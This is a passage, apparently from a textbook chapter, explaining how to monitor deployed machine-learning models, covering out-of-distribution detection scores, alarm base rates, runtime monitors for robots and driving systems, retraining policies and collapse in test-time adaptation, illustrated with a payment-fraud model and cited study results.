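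The maximum probability is nearly useless for detecting anomalous inputs to the fraud model. Flagged payments have a fraud score of 0.40 and all others 0.002, so the maximum probability is 60% for flagged payments and 99.8% for the rest. A low value therefore only identifies payments that the model already flags, while a bizarre payment with a fraud score of 0.002 gets the same 99.8% as an ordinary one.

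The energy score uses the logits z instead of the probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the animal classifier gives one photograph the logits 10, 5 and 5, and another 2, −3 and −3. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both photographs, so both get a maximum probability of 98.7%. Their energies are −10.0 and −2.0. Training tends to produce large logits for familiar inputs, so the higher energy of the second photograph suggests that it is less familiar.

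Other scores measure distance in feature space, usually in the layer just before the output, where each input has become a list of numbers f(x). For the Mahalanobis score, the engineers compute the average feature vector μ_k of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

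If a single class has two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, because the features normally rise together and the second point breaks that pattern.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that the Mahalanobis score relies on each class forming a roughly Gaussian cloud of similar shape, an assumption that may not hold in deep networks. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by measuring how far a new input's feature vector is from the closest ones from the training examples. However, the company has to store the training vectors, search them for every payment and update them as the reference data change.

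Activation monitors instead record which neuron activations occurred in training. The simplest version stores each neuron's minimum and maximum and raises an alarm if a new input produces an activation outside any of these ranges. Together the ranges form a box, which can miss unusual combinations of values. For example, a box from −3 to 3 for two neurons accepts (2, −2) even if training produced only combinations such as (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore divide the training examples of each class into clusters and fit a smaller box to each. For each box of the predicted class, they count the monitored values that lie outside it, and their basic score is the lowest of these counts. Because the minimum and maximum depend on the most extreme examples, a single corrupted training record can widen a box. Leaving out training examples that the network misclassified reduces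 this risk.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the AUC from the previous section with anomalies in place of frauds, so it measures how often a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random familiar input. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. Engineers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, then measure the share of ordinary inputs that also trigger an alarm. Many papers on image classifiers instead treat familiar inputs as the positives. The threshold then accepts 95% of familiar images, and FPR@95 is the share of unknown images it also accepts. The benchmark results below use this second definition, so an FPR@95 of 65% means that the detector catches 35% of unknown images and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

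Neither measure depends on how common anomalies are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 payments are anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Payments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | 499.5 |

Only 9.5 of 509 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need about 42 hours of work a day to find nine or ten anomalies. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. With the detector that catches 35% of anomalies, only 0.7% of alarms would be real.

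### Results on unknown classes

Much of the research on image classifiers uses OpenOOD, a benchmark with common datasets, procedures and measures. According to Genç (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, it divides its test sets into near sets, which resemble the familiar classes, and far sets, which differ more. Near sets are much harder for detectors. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) introduces a detector built on a model that relates images to text. With the everyday objects of ImageNet as the familiar classes, the paper reports an FPR@95 of 60.9% on NINCO, a near set, and 18.2% on photographs of textures, a far set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector accepted 37% of images from CIFAR-100 but almost no handwritten digits.

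Activation monitors also do worse on near sets than on far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the default version of Yahiaoui and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 88.0% on far sets and 77.5% on near ones. Monitoring four convolutional layers as well as the last layer before the output raised the far result from 83.5% to 89.9% but lowered the near one from 79.6% to 76.2%. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which hardly distinguish two similar kinds of object.

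Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Its validation set contains images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, with the label "electric ray". Human annotators kept 655 such images after they had agreed on what each one showed. The researchers then tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. For one of the strongest classifiers, EVA02-L, the table gives the best result that any of the 21 detectors achieved on each dataset:

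| Unknown images | Accepted as familiar (FPR@95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

On the new dataset, even the best pairing of the eight classifiers with a detector accepted 64.4% of unknown images. A version of the Mahalanobis score performed best for six of the eight classifiers, but only slightly better than the next detector. The last two rows show that AUROC and FPR@95 can rank datasets differently.

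These figures describe an unusually hard case. People had already mistaken every image for one of the familiar classes, and more than half the images show a close relative of the class on the label. But the table overstates how well detectors would perform in use, because it lists the best detector for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results. A company can't choose a detector that way for anomalies it hasn't seen yet.

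A detector built on a model that relates images to text can use a list of names for things outside the familiar classes. It measures how much of an image's similarity falls on those names and how much on the familiar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class. Using these names, eight such models had an average FPR@95 of 58.6%, compared with 74.6% for names from a general dictionary. The average fell to 13.8% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unknown objects. The models could mostly distinguish unknown objects from familiar ones when given the right names, but nobody has a complete list of the objects a deployed system may encounter.

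Errors in the test sets also distort such comparisons. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that Places, a popular set of "unknown" scenes, overlaps with the ImageNet classes by almost 60%. A detector that correctly accepts one of these overlapping images is marked wrong. The type of data also matters. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most detectors were developed and tuned on natural photographs, so its experiments search for new settings on each benchmark. The payment company should expect to search for new settings on its own data.

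### Familiar classes under changed conditions

*COOkeD* (2025) treats an image of a known class in unusual conditions, such as a cat in fog, as in-distribution because the classifier should still recognise it. It flags only classes that were absent from training. ClusterMine also holds that a detector should flag new classes and tolerate changed conditions, but it reports that existing detectors for ordinary classifiers are susceptible to changes in conditions.

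The standard tests can hide this weakness. *COOkeD* points out that far test sets differ from the familiar images in visual style as well as in their classes, which makes them easier to detect. A detector may score well on them largely because it responds to style. Style helps much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k, because its images come from the same collection as the familiar ones. The "full-spectrum" setting, which *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends, is a fairer test. It also requires the detector to accept familiar classes under changed conditions.

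Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag inputs from familiar classes under changed conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that it should, since changed conditions can make a network's output unreliable. This view is more useful for the payment company. Almost every payment is either fraudulent or honest, so the fraud model rarely receives an input from an unknown class. Apart from corrupted records, its unusual inputs come from familiar classes under changed conditions, and a detector that ignored all of them would have little left to detect.

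Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on inputs far from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that this improved detection of most unknown classes but could significantly reduce accuracy on familiar classes when conditions changed.

### Novelty or error?

A company wants to detect wrong predictions, and an unusual input is only a rough sign of one. A customer's first purchase in Iceland may be unlike anything in the reference data and still correctly get a low fraud score, while a thief's small grocery purchase can get a low score by mistake because it looks ordinary. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, raise this objection to novelty detection in robots. They add that a novelty detector judges only the current state, so it may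 react too late to prevent a failure.

The alternative is to predict the model's errors directly, as the second model of Amoukou and colleagues does. But an error predictor must be trained on past errors, which may be too dangerous to collect in a robot or a vehicle. Even a long list of old failures is little help in predicting a new kind. A novelty detector needs only ordinary data, so it may still detect an input unlike any earlier failure.

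Liu and colleagues combine the two. Their monitor simulates 200 possible futures of a robot arm, each ten steps long. It requests human supervision if the predicted states are too far from their nearest neighbours in human demonstrations. Otherwise, a second component estimates whether the predicted states lead to failure. This component is trained on the moments just before a human supervisor chose to intervene, so it can learn without the robot having to fail. After three rounds of training on a real coffee-packing task, the robot and its supervisor succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, against 57.5% with an earlier monitoring method. The monitor was still far from exact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the failures it detected and those people had marked ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across four tasks.

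A monitor can also check whether a model behaves consistently, which doesn't depend on the input being novel or on records of past errors. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, note that a monitor which looks only at the input can't detect a fault inside the model, such as the effect of wrong training labels. Their monitor mirrors each image from a car's camera and runs the driving model again. The steering angle should reverse, and the monitor treats a large deviation from this as a warning. On a small physical vehicle, the method identified up to 65% of external anomalies such as fog and up to 100% of internal ones. The payment company could add one cent to a payment and check that the score hardly changes. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a prediction is right, since a model can be consistently wrong.

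### How a fixed threshold goes stale

Suppose the payment company sets its threshold so that 5% of reference payments exceed it. If the anomaly scores follow a normal distribution and holiday shopping raises their average by half a standard deviation, 12.6% of ordinary payments exceed the threshold, and the company gets about 1,260 false alarms a day instead of 500. If the average falls by the same amount, the company gets only about 160, but some anomalies may now fall below the threshold. Retraining the model also changes its features, so the company has to recompute distances, activation ranges and thresholds after every update.

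A threshold can also fail from the start if engineers calibrate it under conditions that differ from those in which the monitor runs. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives an example from machine maintenance. A model reads the last 30 cycles of an engine's sensor data and predicts how many cycles remain before the engine fails. The monitor compares each prediction with the last k predictions it accepted for that engine. Remaining life can't rise, and it can fall by at most one with each cycle. If the accepted predictions imply 60 remaining cycles and the new one is 85, the deviation is 25. When the deviation exceeds the threshold, the monitor passes the case to a human and leaves the rejected prediction out of the history.

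The researchers first set the threshold from the scores of single windows, aiming to escalate 5% of clean ones. They then ran the monitor on all 10,196 windows of 100 test engines in FD001, a simulated dataset. With k = 5, it escalated 14.0% of clean windows. For one engine in ten, it escalated about a third or more of the clean windows. A rejected window doesn't update the history, so the monitor compares the next window with outdated predictions and may reject that one too. Consecutive windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent.

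To repair this, Arunkumar and colleagues calibrate on whole engine histories. They run the complete monitor on m clean histories and multiply its thresholds by a factor λ. For each history, they record the share of windows that the monitor escalates, taking the largest share at that factor or any wider one. They choose the smallest λ for which

(sum of the m shares + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%

With 50 histories, the average share can be at most 3.1%. With 19, the monitor must not escalate any clean window in any history, and with fewer than 19, no useful threshold meets the condition.

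| Accepted predictions in history (k) | Clean windows escalated, single-window calibration | Whole-history calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The version with k = 30 met the target from the start, so the 14% applies to a monitor with a short memory and not to the method in general. The guarantee holds only if the full histories of new engines resemble those of the calibration engines, including their operating conditions and how they wear out. It also limits only the expected average, and with k = 5, one engine in ten still had at least 8.4% of its clean windows escalated after the correction.

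Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately broke the first condition in a simulation by calibrating on smoothly behaving engines and then running the monitor on engines that switched between operating conditions. The average stayed at 4.0%, but one of ten repetitions reached 6.1%. Wider thresholds also have a drawback. On simulated engines that ran until they failed, the correction reduced false escalations from 9.8% to 3.3%, but it raised the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could trigger needless maintenance unnoticed from 7.6% to 12.3%.

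A card monitor that compares each payment with the last five it accepted could fail in the same way. If the customer moves abroad, it may reject every new payment and never learn the new pattern. The company has plenty of card histories to calibrate on whole histories, but last year's may not resemble this year's.

### Using time and several modules

Some failures develop across several parts of a system while each part looks normal. In a self-driving car, perception may get a nearby vehicle's position slightly wrong, prediction may then forecast that the vehicle will stay in its lane, and planning may choose a path that would be safe if it did. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors the messages from all these modules together. Its network takes the last five frames, at 20 frames a second, and estimates the probability of a collision within three seconds.

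They tested it in a simulator on Baidu's Apollo driving software, at an unprotected intersection and on a highway where vehicles cut in. The table shows the results of removing parts of the input. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they set the threshold to target false alarms on 5% of safe frames.

| Input | F1, highway | F1, intersection |
|---|---|---|
| All modules, 1 frame | 22.5% | 63.8% |
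| All modules, 5 frames | 30.1% | 67.8% |
| All modules, 7 frames | 28.5% | 65.2% |
| Perception only, 5 frames | 28.3% | 62.0% |
| Perception and prediction, 5 frames | 28.9% | 60.8% |
| Perception, prediction and planning, 5 frames | 26.7% | 65.8% |

Using several frames clearly helped on the highway. The evidence for using several modules is weaker, because adding a module sometimes lowered the result and the highway gain over perception alone was only 1.8 points. The highway test contained 25 collisions, so this gain may be due to chance.

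The experiments also compared detecting novel inputs with predicting errors. Cheng and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on the same messages, using only frames from collision-free runs. Its F1 was 7.5% on the highway and 27.2% at the intersection, far below the collision predictor's. But the predictor had learned from simulated collisions, 36 on the highway and 137 at the intersection, and collecting such data on real roads would be unacceptable.

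A monitor's errors can guide the search for more training data. *EvoEye* uses a search program to create new simulated situations near those where the monitor made large errors, then retrains the monitor on the results. Six more hours of this guided simulation raised F1 to 34.4% on the highway and 71.5% at the intersection. Random sampling for the same time left the highway result at 30.0% and raised the intersection result to 69.3%. Both scenarios are simulations of one driving system, so the benefit on real roads is unknown.

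Base rates also affect the share of alarms that are correct. On the highway, 3.8% of test frames preceded a collision, as did 22% of the frames with an alarm. At the intersection, 15.3% of frames preceded a collision, as did 71% of those with an alarm.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm can prevent harm only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so braking must begin at least 1.25 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. An alarm 1.1 seconds before impact can't prevent the collision, although braking would soften it. An alarm 2.8 seconds before impact leaves about 1.5 seconds to confirm the danger and switch to a fallback.

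At the intersection, the median warning time was 1.1 seconds for a simple rule based on the time to collision and 2.8 seconds for *EvoEye*. On the highway, *EvoEye*'s median was 4.2 seconds. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the effective period for intervention at 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact. The rule warned of all 99 intersection collisions and *EvoEye* of 98, so comparing detection rates alone would have favoured the rule.

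A long warning time can also come from an alarm unrelated to the collision. The precision that Cheng and colleagues report implies that *EvoEye* raised at least one alarm in about 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended safely, and in about 26 of 33 at the intersection. Some of the early warnings before real collisions may therefore have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision. With a threshold chosen to target false alarms on 1% of safe frames, the monitor raised alarms in only about 4 of the 33 safe intersection runs, but it missed 35 of the 99 collisions.

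Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row removes some false alarms but delays warnings. In *EvoEye*, requiring three frames instead of one adds a tenth of a second. At the intersection, this raised the share of warnings that were correct from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of collisions with a warning from 99% to 92%.

If a payment company must approve or block a payment within half a second, an anomaly score that it computes overnight can't stop that payment, however accurate the score is. It can only help the company assess later payments on the same card.

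## Adapting a model while it is in use

If an alarm correctly signals that conditions have changed, someone eventually has to update the model. The payment company can retrain it on a fixed schedule or whenever a monitor raises an alarm. It can also let the model update itself from the payments it scores, which researchers call test-time adaptation when the updates use no labels. Any of these options can make the model worse, so the updated model needs monitoring too.

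### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the mistakes an older model would keep making. In the earlier concept-drift example, the fraud model misses 45 more frauds a day, which costs 4,500 a day at 100 per missed fraud. If retraining costs 20,000 and prevents all of these extra misses, it pays for itself in less than five days. If the drift caused only one extra missed fraud a day, recovering the cost of retraining would take 200 days.

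Label delay limits what retraining can achieve. On the day the fraudsters change their habits, the newest labeled payments are 60 days old, so a model retrained that day learns nothing about the new fraud, even if the alarm was immediate. By day 74 the company has two weeks of labeled payments from the new conditions. Those two weeks make up only 4% of a full year of training data, but training on them alone would discard most of the company's data on older kinds of fraud.

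Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three policies for retraining a simple linear model: on a fixed schedule, when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold, and when the ADWIN detector finds a change in the errors. Each policy allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings over a stream of data, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement was training. The table shows average accuracy after a change halfway through an artificial stream.

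| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule also had the best average on real data about network attacks and loan defaults. The alarms did better only under recurring changes, and that advantage could be due to chance.

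The alarm policies did worse mainly because they used their retraining budgets badly. When retraining was quick, the error-threshold policy used up its whole budget before the change happened. It retrained when the error rate over the last 200 predictions reached 27%, but the normal rate was about 24%. The error rate over 200 predictions varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual change, using just 30% of its budget.

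A strict budget exaggerates the harm of false alarms, because a real company that retrains unnecessarily in March can usually still retrain in June. But the result agrees with that of Gower-Winter and colleagues, whose regularly retrained forests beat models with built-in drift detection. Dasari also tried ADWIN on a public dataset of card payments. In 51 of 54 settings, false alarms used up the whole retraining budget before the midpoint of the data. He attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which makes the error rate volatile.

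Scheduled retraining can also fail if training and release take longer than the interval between runs. Dasari scheduled a retraining every 500 observations, but training and release took 520 observations, so the system skipped every second retraining. A company that schedules weekly retraining with an eight-day pipeline would also skip every second run.

When the model also updated itself after every labeled observation, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Dasari therefore recommends investing in such updates before investing in better alarms. However, his experiments supplied each label immediately after the prediction, and the forecasting results later in this section show that outcomes can depend heavily on when labels arrive.

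An algorithm can also learn when to update a model. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained one on flight-delay data. It updated the model in 1.6% of time windows and achieved an F1 of 20.7%, while a fixed schedule updated it in 9.9% and achieved 17.2%. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so labeling every flight "late" gives an F1 of about 30%. Both methods scored below that, so the comparison is weak evidence about when to retrain a useful model.

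### Updating a model without labels

Test-time adaptation avoids label delay by learning from the inputs alone. Most research concerns the classification of images degraded by noise, blur or fog, and many methods adjust the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the mean of each internal value, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data. Fog changes the mean of the internal values, so the layer no longer centres them correctly. The simplest adaptation recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images, without any training.

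Tent, a widely used method, also trains the scales and shifts. Without labels it can't measure errors, so it minimises the average entropy of the model's predictions. For a batch of B inputs, the objective is

L = −(1/B) × Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) × log p(c | x_i)

where p(c | x_i) is the probability that the model gives to class c for input x_i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. With two classes, a 60% prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99% prediction 0.06. After each batch, Tent takes one small step that makes the predictions more confident. This helps if most of them are right.

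Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. At the highest severity, accuracy was 56.5% without adaptation, 79.6% with recomputed statistics and 81.4% with Tent, so most of the gain came from the statistics rather than the training. Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of 75 conditions, all mild. It lost 1.1 points, for example, on slightly brightened images, which the original model already classified well.

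### How a model collapses

A model can reach zero entropy without being right, by assigning every input to the same class with complete confidence. Suppose a classifier receives five photographs of cats and five of dogs. It is 73% confident in each prediction but mistakes one dog for a cat. Suppose also that its only trainable parameter is a shift that adds the same amount to the "cat" logit for every photograph.

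1. Raising the shift makes the six "cat" predictions more confident and the four "dog" predictions less confident. Each prediction has equal weight at first, so the six outweigh the four and the shift rises.
2. In the next batch, the "dog" predictions are closer to 50%, where they have less influence on the gradient. The shift rises faster.
3. Once the shift exceeds 1, the model labels all ten photographs as cats.
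4. All ten predictions now favour a higher shift, so confidence in "cat" approaches 100%.

With a step size of 1 and similar batches each time, the model reaches the third stage after 14 updates. Its entropy falls throughout, so it is improving by its own objective. If it had classified all ten photographs correctly, the two groups would have balanced and the shift would have stayed at zero. A batch that really contained more cats could also start the collapse.

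Tent would be a particularly bad choice for the fraud model. Flagged payments score 0.40, which is below 0.5, so reducing entropy would push their scores towards zero along with all the others. Eventually the model would flag nothing.

### Collapse over millions of images

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested adaptation on much longer streams. It used Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark of distorted ImageNet photographs in which one corruption fades out as another fades in. CCC has three levels of difficulty, and each stream contains about 7.5 million images, or 117,000 batches of 64. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, at each level, averaged over nine streams.

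| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with periodic resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with triggered resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

ETA is a variant of Tent that trains only on predictions it treats as reliable and not redundant. This filter did not prevent collapse. On the hard streams, ETA did worse than the unadapted model and little better than the 0.1% accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Lim and colleagues tracked ten of the classes and found that ETA at first predicted a variety of them and later none.

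Resetting parameters to their original values removes the accumulated errors, but also anything useful the model learned while adapting. The periodic version in the table resets the whole network every 1,000 batches. About 40% of those resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average. The model then took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets.

### Resets triggered by a collapse signal

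The triggered version watches how concentrated the predictions are. It averages the logits of a batch, converts them into probabilities p_c for each class c, and computes

C_t = Σ_c p_c × log p_c

C_t is the negative entropy of the average prediction. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.9 if the average is spread evenly over all of them, −2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten, and 0 if it falls on one. Tent's objective instead uses the entropy of each prediction separately. A healthy model can be confident about every image and still have a low C_t because its predictions differ from one another, whereas a collapsed model makes the same prediction for every image, so its C_t is high. On a hard stream, the correlation between C_t and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

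The system resets as soon as C_t exceeds its moving average. After each reset, the average restarts at −6.2, a deliberately high value that gives the model time to adapt. It then falls towards the usual values of C_t, and eventually an ordinary fluctuation can trigger a reset in a model that is working well. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues found that these extra resets improved accuracy. The moving average also accounts for classes that are always common, such as honest payments.

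A triggered reset restores at least half of the layers, and more if C_t is far above the average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, which errors in the labels a model trains on tend to damage first. The method also pulls important parameters back towards earlier values. The last two rows of the table therefore differ in more than the timing of the resets.

To separate these effects, the researchers removed one component at a time and tested each version with ROID, another adaptation method, on one stream per level. The complete method averaged 38.3% over the three levels. Resetting on a fixed schedule gave 35.9% at the best of four intervals, 20,000 batches. Most of the difference came from the hard stream, where triggered resets reached 21.4% and the fixed schedule 17.2%. Resetting the whole network at each trigger gave 35.4%, about as large a loss as with the fixed schedule.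 Always resetting half of the layers gave 37.9%, so adjusting the extent of each reset added little.

A fixed reset schedule also has to suit the data. In another test, each corruption lasted for a random period, and on a hard stream ROID's accuracy was 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with periodic resets and 21.6% with triggered resets.

Even the best of these results is poor. A model with 17% or 22% accuracy has avoided collapse but is still wrong about four times in five. A company would need an estimate of the model's error rate to decide whether to keep using it.

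### Why a shorter test found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha also looked for collapse and found none. They ran Tent and two other methods, without resets, on 256 batches of images covering six severe corruptions. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 74.4% at first and 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions.

The CCC streams are more than 450 times as long as the shorter test. The periodic schedule in that experiment first resets the model at batch 1,000, long after the shorter test would have ended. Tent also classified most of the images in the shorter test correctly, so it trained mainly on correct predictions, whereas the original model classifies only one image in 77 correctly on the hard CCC streams.

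Difficulty clearly matters, since ETA outperformed the unadapted model on the easy CCC streams but collapsed on hard ones of the same length. But a low starting accuracy doesn't always lead to collapse. Lim and colleagues also repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, for a total of 400,000 images. The original model was 3.1% accurate on them, while ETA reached 30.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. In this test, the first updates probably made enough predictions correct for further training to help.

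The two studies also used different networks and numbers of classes, and nobody has varied all these factors separately. Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams among the conditions they didn't test. A few hundred stable batches before release are therefore weak evidence that a model will stay stable for months.

### Estimating the risk of a changing model

Checking for concentrated predictions detects only one kind of failure. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of an adapting model directly, without labels from the stream. They extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test by averaging the running risk over the successive versions of the model, each tested on the batch it receives.

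In place of the unknown losses, they use a loss proxy, a number that should be high when the loss is high. Their proxy is uncertainty, defined as one minus the highest class probability. A prediction counts as uncertain if this number exceeds a threshold. For the error rate, the lower bound that the test needs is roughly

error rate ≥ share of uncertain predictions in use − share of uncertain but correct predictions in the reference data

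Suppose 10% of the labeled reference predictions were uncertain but correct. If 45% of current predictions are uncertain, at least 35% of current predictions should be wrong. The test subtracts a margin for sampling error from this estimate, using a confidence sequence so that it can be repeated after every batch.

The bound assumes that uncertain but correct predictions do not become more common in use. If their share rises to 15%, only 30% of predictions are both uncertain and wrong, and the estimate of 35% may be too high. The estimate still holds if at least 5% of predictions are confident but wrong, because the bound does not count those errors. The similar method of Amoukou and colleagues makes no such allowance.

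The threshold can't stay fixed, because Tent lowers the model's uncertainty over time. A typical wrong prediction might have an uncertainty of 0.4 at first and 0.1 after many updates. With a fixed threshold of 0.3, the monitor would count fewer uncertain predictions even as the model got worse. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after every update. They run the updated model on the same 1,000 labeled reference images and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones on those images.

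The monitor was tested with four adaptation methods, including Tent, using a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%. On ImageNet photographs with the most severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected a harmful shift in school portraits from later years. It raised no alarm on undistorted photographs or on satellite images whose error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In a separate test with slowly increasing noise, the bound computed without labels stayed close to the one computed with labels.

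They also induced a collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. After a few updates the model assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. A collapsed model can be very confident, but the monitor probably detected this one because its threshold had been refitted. The collapsed model is also wrong about nearly all the reference images, so the best threshold for those images counts almost every prediction as uncertain.

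The payment company could apply the same idea more simply by running each updated model on a stored set of labeled payments. If the new version no longer catches old frauds, the company can find out the same day. But this check can't show whether the model catches new kinds of fraud.

The uncertainty proxy failed for two methods that adapt only the last layer of a network. These methods keep a list of numbers called a prototype for each class and rescale it at every step. At the start of adaptation, the rescaling makes the uncertainties of different images so similar that they hardly separate right from wrong predictions. The bound became too loose, and the monitor missed severe shifts. The distance from an image's features to the nearest prototype worked better as a proxy. The proxy therefore has to suit the adaptation method, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check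 the underlying assumption without labels from the stream.

### Monitors that share feedback with the learner

Some models do receive the correct answers eventually, so they can learn from real errors. It is then tempting to give the same errors to the monitor. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this design on forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar data. A large pretrained model forecasts the next 96 values and never changes. A small adapter learns to correct each forecast, and a conformal test martingale monitors the adapter's errors. (Feedback that runs through customers and fraudsters, who react to a model's decisions, is a different problem and comes in a later section.)

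The martingale's guarantee requires exchangeable errors, and overlapping labels violate that requirement. The system makes a new 96-step forecast at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 label values. Likewise, if the payment company forecast its fraud losses for the next 30 days every morning, one bad day would affect the errors of 30 forecasts in a row.

If the errors at different times are independent, the total errors of two forecasts made k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is about 0.99 for consecutive forecasts. A single unusual event can therefore produce a long run of small p-values. With the betting rule described earlier, ten p-values of 0.02 in a row multiply the bettor's wealth by about 50. Such a run would be powerful evidence of a change if the data were independent, but here the monitor is counting the same event ten times.

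Han and colleagues isolated this effect in simulations where nothing changed. In one version, each forecast had fresh labels, while in the other, consecutive forecasts shared some of their labels. The table shows how many of 60 runs crossed the alarm threshold. The ranges show how that count varied with random tie-breaking.

| Source of the scores | Fresh labels | Overlapping labels |
|---|---|---|
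| A model with the true parameters | 2 or 3 | 58 or 59 |
| An adapter that is still learning | 1 or 2 | 54 or 55 |

At the chosen 5% level, the guarantee allows an average of three false crossings in 60 runs. Using only every 96th score removes the overlap and restores the guarantee for the model with the true parameters. It reduced false crossings for the learning adapter, but no theorem applies in that case. The monitor receives far less data this way, so it may react more slowly.

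These alarms also occur without adaptation. On the real data, the errors of the frozen forecasting models crossed the threshold in all 45 runs. But an adapter can add false alarms. In another simulation without any change, the adapter was still estimating the size of the ordinary noise. As that estimate settled, the average score rose from 90 to 96, and the test crossed its threshold in all 60 runs. With the noise estimate held fixed, the test crossed it in only one run.

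Responding to a false alarm can do more damage than ignoring it. In this system, an alarm discards the adapter's estimate of how certain its corrections are, so the next few errors have a large effect on them. As a result, a brief disturbance in the weather data made the forecasts diverge for two of the three forecasting models. The third model's forecasts did not diverge, but their squared error ended at about 3, compared with 0.36 for an adapter without the monitor. Keeping the certainty estimate after an alarm prevented most of the damage. The false resets in Lim and colleagues' experiment were harmless because they restored parameters from a model that had already worked.

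### Comparing with a frozen copy

Han and colleagues also compared the adapter with the frozen model on 15 combinations of model and data. The adapter did better in 12 of them when it received each label immediately, which is impossible in practice because the future values don't exist yet. It nearly always did worse with two realistic kinds of feedback. When each new value updated the corrections for all earlier forecasts of that value, the adapter did worse in 14 of the 15 combinations, and its median squared error was 34% above the frozen model's. When it had to wait 96 steps for the complete label, it did worse in all 15, and its median squared error was 60% above the frozen model's.

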